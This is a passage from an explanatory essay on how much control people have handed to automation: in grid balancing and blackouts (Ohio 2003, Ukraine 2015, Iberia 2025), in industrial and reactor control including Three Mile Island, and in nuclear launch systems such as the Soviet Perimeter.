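NI_A is the actual net power flowing out to neighbouring areas, and NI_S is the scheduled amount. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B is a negative number that represents how much help the area must give the whole grid when the frequency changes, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. The 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. I_ME corrects for meter errors. The western grid adds another term to correct electric clocks that have drifted.

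The frequency term prevents AGC from reversing the governors' response. Suppose a power station fails in a neighbouring area. The frequency drops everywhere, governors in the first area raise its output, and more power flows out than scheduled. If AGC used only that flow, it would treat the extra power as an error and reduce output. The frequency term roughly cancels the extra flow, so the first area's ACE stays near zero and the neighbour's becomes strongly negative.

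In NERC's example, an area is buying 300 MW but taking in 310 MW. Its B is −50, and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. With no meter error,

ACE = (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × (60.01 − 60.00) = −10 + 5 = −5 MW

The area should be generating 5 MW more, even though the grid as a whole has a small surplus. It is taking 10 MW too much from its neighbours, and only 5 MW of that counts as its share of bringing the frequency down.

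Control systems must repeat this calculation at least every six seconds, or 14,400 times a day. If every adjustment counted equally, the grid would score close to 1 on the completeness measure C. But people can do a rougher version of the job for a while. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005) required balancing authorities to maintain and test backup power for AGC, show operators the ACE in real time, and adjust generation by hand if AGC stopped working. Manual control is realistic because the governors still handle the first few seconds.

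### An alarm failure in Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. According to the 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators received no new alarms and took well over an hour to realise that the software had failed. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and relays correctly disconnected each line.

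The operators had other chances to find out. A neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and didn't follow it up. FirstEnergy's technicians knew the computer running the alarms had crashed, but they restarted it without checking with the operators that the alarms were working. The regional coordinator was supposed to notice problems a utility missed, but one of its analysts had turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the network's condition and forgotten to turn them back on. These are errors of omission of the kind Kahn and colleagues describe.

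The task force calculated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another major line, Sammis–Star, was lost could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this when voltage was low, so the decision was left to operators who didn't know it was needed.

At 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although nothing had touched the line. This type of relay divides the voltage by the current and trips when the result is low. A short circuit gives a low result because the voltage collapses while the current surges. A heavily loaded line on a weakened grid can also give a low result, so the relay can disconnect a line that has no short circuit. The line's power moved onto other lines, more relays acted, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down. Most of this equipment was working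 as designed. The relays also prevented much physical damage, which made it easier to restore power.

Machines therefore took almost every action in the last seven minutes, but the most important decision was up to people during the hour before. They relied on software to know that a decision was needed, much like the flood-barrier officer who sees only a forecast.

In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards, which took effect in 2007. Later rules made utilities set their relays to tolerate heavier loads, but the relays still disconnected lines automatically. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) led an effort to install more precise sensors across the grid, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The remedies gave operators better information and training, and changed when relays would act.

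### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers, and disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

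The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the attack, and that staff were still operating breakers manually. The attack had forced the companies to take back a delegated task for months. They could do so because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. Zetter also reported that many American grid control systems had no such backup.

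The crews replaced only the slowest layer of control. Relays and governors kept working automatically, and most of Ukraine's grid had stayed live, so power was available as soon as someone closed a breaker. The case is good evidence that people can do without remote switching for a while, but it provides no evidence about whether they could run a grid without its faster automation.

The attack in Ukraine made manual equipment look more valuable. In December 2019 Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, whose sponsors cited the attack. The act set up a pilot programme at the national laboratories to study ways of protecting the grid, including analogue and other non-digital controls, but it did not require utilities to keep a manual fallback.

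### Too slow by hand in Spain, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem. Voltage can be too high in one part of a grid and normal in another. Operators control it mainly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and equipment. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage.

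Spanish operators could lower the voltage by manually connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Power stations can absorb reactive power too, but Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output. If a plant's output fell, it absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the voltage.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026) from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, gives the sequence of events almost to the second. The table combines this sequence with details from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

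| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spain and France reduce exports and reconnect lines to calm it | Operators |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and some small ones disconnect | Mostly plant controls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | Protection system |
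| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects | Mostly protection systems |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Automatic defence schemes |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | Protection system |

The operators' measures calmed the power swings but also raised the voltage. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there wasn't time to connect the rest. The last large disconnection in the table came just 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that Spain had not widely adopted automatic switching for such equipment.

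Meanwhile, the automatic systems made the problem worse. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The panel found that some protection systems acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Trading firms had a similar effect when they pulled out during the Flash Crash.

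Load shedding worked as designed but failed because it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. The underlying problem here was high voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The panel found no single cause for the blackout, whether slow people or badly set machines, and declined to assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had argued that the power stations it scheduled that day were sufficient to provide dynamic voltage control. The panel found that several large conventional stations met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time, and that Spanish rules set no financial penalty for missing them. The scheduled control may therefore have been sufficient on paper but not in practice. Red Eléctrica had also said that the grid had more than the recommended *inertia*,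 the momentum of its spinning machines. The panel concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

The panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically because people, who still did this by hand in 2025, were too slow. The panel's simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, which makes the recommendation plausible. But automatic reactors alone wouldn't solve the problem of plants disconnecting too early, as some did. The panel therefore also wants grid operators to check protection settings and plants to respond to voltage, though all its recommendations are voluntary.

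People played a much larger role in restoring the grid. Operators have to start with power stations that need no outside electricity to start, then add demand gradually so that each small restored area stays in balance. Several attempts failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems failed at some power stations and distribution companies, and small solar plants that operators couldn't control made the restored areas unstable. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years.

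### What grid operators let AI do

Grid operators mostly use recent AI to forecast conditions and advise staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and systems that give operators real-time recommendations but leave the decisions to them. PJM (2024), which runs the largest US electricity market, reported on its own trials and warned that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy also discuss AI as support for reliability.

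Some of the work is even further from real-time control. ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are using machine learning to help plan new connections to the grid, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

Forecasting can be part of controlling the grid. If the software that sets generators' output uses a demand forecast, a bad forecast changes what power stations do without anyone approving the change. Operators can correct the result, but only after they notice the error.

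The US government is funding AI that would advise operators more directly. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is paying for tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a national laboratory's tool that sorts SCADA alarms, which could help an operator facing hundreds of them at once. But FirstEnergy's experience suggests that an alarm tool can have great influence without controlling any breakers. An operator might eventually notice that a screen has stopped updating, but would find it much harder to spot an important alarm that AI has ranked too low.

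PNNL and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools in a simulated control room. Language models can give false answers, so the researchers are combining learned models with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves. According to AZoM, the tools could, for example, help operators decide which lines to shut off during a wildfire. A PNNL researcher said the aim was to "augment human oversight".

A *closed-loop* system acts on its own conclusions and then responds to the results. Relays, governors and AGC have worked this way for decades, but they follow fixed rules, like the ACE calculation above, that an engineer can check. No North American grid operator appears to let a system that learned its behaviour from data switch major transmission lines or cut off customers by itself.

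Machine learning could be adopted first in protection, the fastest layer of grid control. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written by a committee of protection engineers, includes among its emerging uses neural networks that detect faults with very little current, such as a fallen wire lying on dry ground, which ordinary relays can miss. Connecting such a detector directly to a breaker wouldn't remove a person from the decision, because relays have always tripped breakers without human approval. That may make the change easier to accept than AI in the control room, although a false detection would still cut off customers' power.

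NERC requires organisations that balance supply and demand, run the main transmission lines or coordinate a region to staff their real-time positions with certified operators, who need continuing training to keep their certificates. This requirement keeps people in the control room but doesn't specify how much the software may do. PNNL has offered training that counts towards certification, and has worked on teaching operators about AI. In earlier exercises with four utilities, its trainers questioned operators during simulations to find out how well they understood what was happening. Tests like this are a better guide to whether operators could take over than their presence at the desk.

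New York's auditors have warned of a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Uneven adoption could also cause problems. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which a grid's overall performance began to decline as more of its operators gained AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and operators without it struggled to interpret and respond to those actions. Because these were simulations, they show only that the problem is possible.

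Customers may delegate more to AI than control rooms do. RAND also modelled a very cold week in Europe with AI automatically adjusting heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, this more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Building owners can adopt such systems without asking a grid operator, but if thousands of buildings respond to the same signal, they could shift demand as suddenly as a power station failing. Spain had a small-scale version of this problem in 2025, when rooftop solar systems that grid operators could neither see nor control disconnected automatically as the voltage rose.

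## Industrial plants and reactors, where some safety actions are denied to people

Refineries and chemical plants had automatic controllers on their valves before they had computers. Computers later took over part of the operators' remaining job, which was setting the controllers' targets. Operators can still switch most controllers to manual, and they often do. In nuclear reactors, however, regulators expect machines to start the most urgent emergency systems, and in Britain they also expect designers to prevent operators from cancelling an emergency action that is working correctly.

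### How a control loop works

A *feedback loop* measures something, compares the measurement with a target called the *set point*, and moves a valve or motor to reduce the difference. Controllers that did this with compressed air became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s, according to Pitt, in *Taking a Look Back at Control*. Most controllers now use a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

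u = u₀ + K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D (de/dt)

Here u is how far the valve is open, u₀ is its starting value, and e is the error, which is the set point minus the measurement. Engineers choose the three constants. The first term after u₀ responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

Suppose a steam valve heats a tank that should be at 80°C. The tank was 3° too cold when the controller started two minutes ago, and the error has since fallen steadily to 2°. With constants of 5, 1 and 4 (in percentage points of valve opening, with time in minutes), the controller opens the valve by 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 points from its starting position. The third term is negative because the tank is warming, and it reduces the valve opening to avoid overshooting.

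The formula doesn't determine whether 80°C is a sensible target. People still made that decision when compressed air took over the valves, and computers later took over part of it.

### From advice to direct control

At first, plant computers only advised operators. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a machine that reads a plant's instruments and calculates yields, heat balances and catalyst consumption. The operator uses the results to reset the controllers, so the computer's calculations affect the valves only through a person.

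In *supervisory control*, the computer changes the set points itself, while the older controllers still move the valves. Texaco did this in 1959 at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, with a computer called the RW-300. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits the system with making the process more efficient and reducing the cost of replacing catalyst. The museum describes the process as polymerization, but a reader's letter in the International Society of Automation's *Your Letters* places the event on a catalytic isomerization unit and dates it to 15 March. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a former paper-industry engineer recalls being "a bit spooked" by a later system of this kind when he first saw the knobs on the control panel turning by themselves as an IBM 1800 computer changed the set points.

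In *direct digital control*, the computer replaces the separate controllers and sets the valves itself. Monsanto and the British company ICI both adopted it in 1962, according to Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control*. ICI used a Ferranti Argus computer at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, Lancashire. Åström and Wittenmark's textbook *Computer-Controlled Systems* reports that the computer took 224 measurements and controlled 129 valves. It ran until 1969, and Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* describes it as "said to be" the first of its kind in industry.

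Direct control made a whole plant depend on one computer. In 1975 Honeywell and Yokogawa began selling *distributed control systems*, which divide the control loops among many small computers connected to the operators' screens. If one computer fails, the failure affects only the loops it controls. SCADA, which the electric grid uses, does a similar job over longer distances but leaves more of the control to equipment on site.

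Engineers had worked out the idea of computer control by the early 1950s, but *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995) explains that its use had to wait for small, reliable computers. Adoption was then uneven. By the mid-1960s the steel industry had almost a fifth of the world's process-control computers, according to Aylen's *Megabytes for metals*. Åström and Wittenmark put the total number of these computers at about 5,000 in 1970 and 50,000 in 1975. The pace of adoption does not seem to have depended on a rule permitting it. Supervisory control was also easy to adopt because the old controllers would hold their last set points if the computer failed.

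### Switching back to manual

Operators of these plants routinely take individual control loops out of automatic. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller report on about 26,000 PID controllers around 2000. They classed 36% as "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the sampled time. They also say that operators had taken almost 30% of sampled controllers out of automatic. ISA cites the same proportion from an earlier investigation by an executive at the control company Techmation.

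Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, which sold software for finding badly performing controllers, so they had a commercial reason to stress the problem. Some open loops are harmless, such as a bypass used only during start-up. But even if half of that 30% were harmless, people would still have been running about one loop in seven by hand when it was meant to run automatically.

Desborough and Miller describe how this can happen. A night-shift operator retunes a controller to maximize output. The next day's operator, who doesn't know about the change, is trying to save energy and keeps getting alarms from that controller. He switches it to manual, which stops the alarms but wastes some energy, and then has to keep adjusting the valve himself. Operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift, from changing set points to moving valves directly. Many of these make the plant easier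 to run but less profitable.

Operators also limit more advanced software. *Model predictive control* uses a model of the process to adjust many set points together. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of these systems were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening the limits on what the software could do. The restricted systems were formally in control but could change almost nothing, which is the reverse of an official approving everything a machine proposes.

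An operator can easily take back control of one loop because hundreds of others stay automatic. A typical site has between 500 and 5,000 loops, so taking over single loops doesn't show that a crew could run the whole plant by hand.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear reactor also has ordinary control loops, plus a separate protection system that shuts it down when a measurement such as pressure, temperature or neutron level passes a limit. In many designs, four independent sensors measure the same thing, and the reactor shuts down if any two readings pass the limit. This is called two-out-of-four voting.

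Requiring more sensors to vote for a shutdown makes needless shutdowns less likely but missed emergencies more likely. The table assumes, for illustration, that each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false one during some period, and that sensors fail independently.

| Sensors needed to shut down | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a needless shutdown |
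| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

With two-out-of-four voting, the system misses an emergency only if at least three sensors fail. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of failing, the probability of this is about 4 in a million. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing while the other three continue with two-out-of-three voting.

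The calculation is too optimistic if one cause can disable several sensors. Ice did this on the Lufthansa A321, and the aircraft's computers rejected the only correct reading. Four identical computers can also share a software fault. US regulators therefore expect plants with digital protection systems to guard against shared faults, often with a backup of a different design.

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, the system shuts the reactor down by cutting power to the devices that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure has the same effect, so the reactor doesn't need electricity to shut down. It still needs cooling afterwards, because radioactive decay in the fuel produces about 7% of full power at first and around 1% some hours later.

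### The 30-minute rule

Emergency cooling therefore has to start quickly after some accidents, and regulators don't let designers rely on people to start it. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, sets out the usual principle that safety systems should start automatically after any fast-acting fault and the plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the control room learns that a safety system is needed. The association of western European regulators has a similar rule but counts from the fault itself.

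Speed is one reason for the 30-minute rule, but the rule also rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are stressed, faced with many alarms, and not yet fully aware of what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes don't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

During those 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed. But they should be unable to switch off or reduce a working safety system while the protection signal is still active. By taking away this one power, regulators went further than aviation authorities, who told pilots to obey TCAS but left them able to fly against it.

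The principle also has exceptions. A crane driver can be expected to respond sooner, because he is already controlling the load and the right action is always to stop. ONR considers older plants case by case and does not apply the 30-minute expectation to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for.

American practice is less uniform. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), or ANSI/ANS-58.8, set minimum response times that designers had to assume for operators. Designers used them to decide whether a person could perform a safety action or a machine had to. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate and check the time limits for manual actions.

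In *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that more plants had recently been relying on operators where the original design relied on machines, or changing how quickly operators had to respond. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner found that an emergency water intake could not supply the designed flow after an earthquake. It planned for operators to shut off less important users of the water, and assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last for an hour. The NRC penalised the company, partly because operators' mistakes could cause accidents that nobody had analysed.

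At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, emergency cooling pumps had to switch to a new source of water before a tank ran low. The plant had partly automated this manual task, but operators still had to take more than ten actions. In 1996 it cut the time allowed for these actions to 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that operators could finish in time if a valve failed to close automatically, and the plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure.

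Plant owners may rely on operators in such cases because writing a new procedure costs less than replacing equipment. The NRC allowed limited manual actions if a plant could justify them, but it wrote in its guidance that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". This is the clearest example so far of a regulator blocking a return to human control.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

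At about 4 a.m., pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed, but it did not close when the pressure fell. Cooling water began to escape as steam.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and delivered 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but within a few minutes the operators cut this to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and some of the fuel probably melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in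 October 1979, concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the emergency water on.

They reduced it because they thought the system had too much water. They were watching the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to keep the pressure steady. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, since they could then lose control of the pressure. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so the tank was filling while the rest of the system was losing water. No instrument showed the water level around the core. As NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, designers had seen no need for one because the vessel holding the core was always full in normal operation.

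Other information was available, but the control room made it hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and then jammed. The operators could have worked out from the pressure and temperature readings together that the cooling water was boiling, but no display combined them.

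The mistake was also predictable. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open and operators also wrongly reduced the emergency water. The consequences were minor because the reactor was at only 9% power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing another valve. Thirteen months before the accident in Pennsylvania, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, urged the company to issue clear instructions, but it issued no new ones.

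The President's Commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it did not consider "operator error" the fundamental cause. Designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which develop so fast that machines must respond. They had studied small leaks much less, which happen more often and leave time for human judgement. Operators therefore had to handle the accidents that designers had studied least. Bainbridge later described a similar pattern, in which people get the tasks left over from automation.

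### More automation or better displays?

The accident supports both, though the argument for better information is stronger. The automatic equipment responded correctly, and people overrode it. Thomas Pigford, a member of the Commission, stressed in a separate statement that the safety equipment had worked, and thought the report's emphasis on people obscured this.

A rule like ONR's would have stopped the operators from cutting the water in the first half hour, as long as the protection signal persisted. But the valve leaked for more than two hours, so the operators also needed to know that it was open. If they had still believed the light after 30 minutes, they could have made the same mistake then, perhaps with less damage.

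Removing the operators' authority entirely would also be risky. On the 737 MAX, one crew survived an MCAS failure because they could switch off the motor it used. ONR forbids operators to negate a *correct* safety action, but designers must decide in advance how the equipment will distinguish correct actions from mistaken ones. Multiple sensors and voting make this more feasible in a reactor than it was with MCAS, which relied on a single sensor.

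The President's Commission recommended accredited training schools, regular simulator practice, clearer procedures, instruments showing the actual position of valves, and computer displays of the most important measurements. According to the NRC, plants improved their training, instruments, and ability to shut down automatically in the following years. New emergency procedures were based on symptoms, so operators could respond to falling pressure or poor cooling without first diagnosing the accident.

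The NRC also considered automating more of the operators' emergency work. Its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* assumed that trained operators under high stress would fail about once in 100 attempts, and automatic controls about once in 10,000. It also assumed that operators performed 10% of emergency actions in the short term and 50% in the longer term. On those assumptions, the completeness measure C for emergency response would be between 0.5 and 0.9, regardless of how the two periods are weighted.

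Even with such a large assumed advantage for machines, the 1982 estimate was that automating half of the operators' short-term actions and a fifth of their longer-term ones would reduce the total risk to the public by only about 3%, at a cost of $72 million across 143 plants. Most short-term actions were already automatic, which limited the possible gain. The NRC called the uncertainties very large. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators, procedures and plant-by-plant safety studies had dealt with the concern.

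### Controllers that learn from data

Google's data centres were an early large-scale test of a controller that learns from data instead of following a fixed formula like PID. The centres use a lot of electricity to cool their computers, and the best settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers depend on one another and on the weather.

In July 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that it had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how different settings would affect a data centre's energy use. The system recommended settings, and operators applied them. DeepMind said that in a test this cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the energy used for everything except the computers by 15%. But the cut in total electricity use is much smaller. If a data centre uses 1.12 units of electricity for every unit its computers consume, about Google's average at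 the time, cutting the extra 0.12 by 15% saves 0.018 units, or 1.6% of the total.

Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could save energy without their help. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that it was doing so. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose one that should save energy within safety limits. Google had gone from advice to something like supervisory control in about two years. People stopped approving each action mainly because it was tedious, rather than because decisions had to be made in a split second, as in Yampolskiy's examples.

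The safeguards resembled older industrial practice. The AI discarded actions it was not confident about. The data centre's control system checked each instruction against limits that operators had set, and could return to ordinary rules if the AI failed or lost its connection. Operators could also switch the AI off at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower range than it might have used, which made it less efficient. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began.

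Google reported those figures for its own buildings. A later DeepMind experiment with the equipment maker Trane found savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Savings probably depend heavily on how well the building was run before.

Learned control has since reached chemical plants. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, control valves on a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting those valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the program permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa said it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

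In 2025 Yokogawa reported that several such programs were working together to control the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that they had reduced steam and chemical use by 10 to 15%. These claims come from a supplier and cover only parts of plants. Separate protection systems normally remain in place to shut the equipment down if a limit is passed.

No regulator appears to have let a machine-learning system decide when to start or stop a power reactor's emergency equipment. The owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California announced in 2024 that it would use generative AI there to help staff search technical documents.

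## Nuclear launch, where states kept the decision for people

Britain's nuclear regulator expects a reactor to get through about the first 30 minutes of an emergency without human action. A land-based missile can fly between Russia and the United States in less than 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. A president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed would have less time to act than the regulator allows a reactor operator. Even so, there is no good evidence that any state has let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which nobody can recall after launch.

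Machines took over much of the work before and after the launch decision. A Soviet system officially named Perimeter, but better known as Dead Hand, came closest to making the decision itself. Yampolskiy uses it as his example of people surrendering control of nuclear response.

### Five stages from warning to launch

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect launches, and computers raise the alarm | Check the equipment and the images |
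| Assessment | Calculate how many missiles are coming and where they will land | Compare sensors and judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Nothing, as far as anyone outside knows | Choose whether and how to respond |
| Transmission | Carry the coded order to the forces | Send the order and check that it is genuine |
| Launch | Fire and guide the missile | Turn the keys, in most systems |

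*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union arranged these stages. An alarm went from the satellite or radar centre through higher command centres to the General Staff, the top military headquarters, and some alarms seem to have gone all the way automatically. The duty officer there would set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could send a *preliminary command*, which connected the circuits that carry a launch order. In peacetime, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order without it. The leaders would then normally wait for proof of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. They could also choose not to respond.

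In the late 1960s, Soviet planners rejected *launch on warning*, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. They expected many of their missiles to survive an attack in hardened silos, and their radars could not give leaders enough time to decide. From the early 1980s they prepared to launch while an attack was under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions, so less of the decision depended on the warning computers.

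The completeness measure C again depends on how the stages are weighted. Suppose machines do all of the warning and transmission, half of the assessment and launch, and none of the decision. With equal weights, C is 0.6. If the decision has a weight of 0.8 and the other four stages 0.05 each, C falls to 0.15.

### Locks, keys and advance authority

American safeguards mostly protect against a person who acts without orders. Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. Two officers in an underground capsule control a group of Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type. They check an order against sealed codes and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second capsule normally has to do the same before any missile fires.

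Coded locks came later, after members of Congress visiting Europe in 1960 saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little to stop the pilots from taking off and using them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. A weapon with such a lock, called a *permissive action link*, won't arm until someone enters a code that a higher authority holds.

None of these safeguards restricts the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Podvig thinks the Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not do so alone. The codes are also a weaker barrier than many people assume. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed to order a full attack and did not have to get them from their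 presidents.

Locks create a problem if the people who hold the codes die before they can release them. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and they could not reach him in time. Blair says such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s. The conditions he lists are a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A computer could check both, but the United States gave the decision to generals and admirals.

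A commander with delegated authority can misread the situation or act too soon, but leaders could at least revise the delegation. US instructions had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, regardless of which country was responsible. President Johnson narrowed them in October 1968. Britain still relies on advance instructions. Each prime minister writes letters that tell the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are locked in safes on board.

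### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. After the Cold War, an American contractor interviewed former Soviet officials about their nuclear planning. Nearly all said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

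Blair gave the first detailed public account of Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. In his description, the system worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station listens for a break in contact with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
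3. If it detects both, the station forms a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to special command rockets, some of them hundreds of miles away.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order.
5. The missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the later steps on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them. Perimeter went into service in January 1985.

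*Wired* later published a fuller account of the conditions, based on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had worked on the system. As IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises it, Perimeter did nothing until a senior official switched it on. It then monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether any link to the General Staff still worked. If one did and no more explosions followed for a while, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

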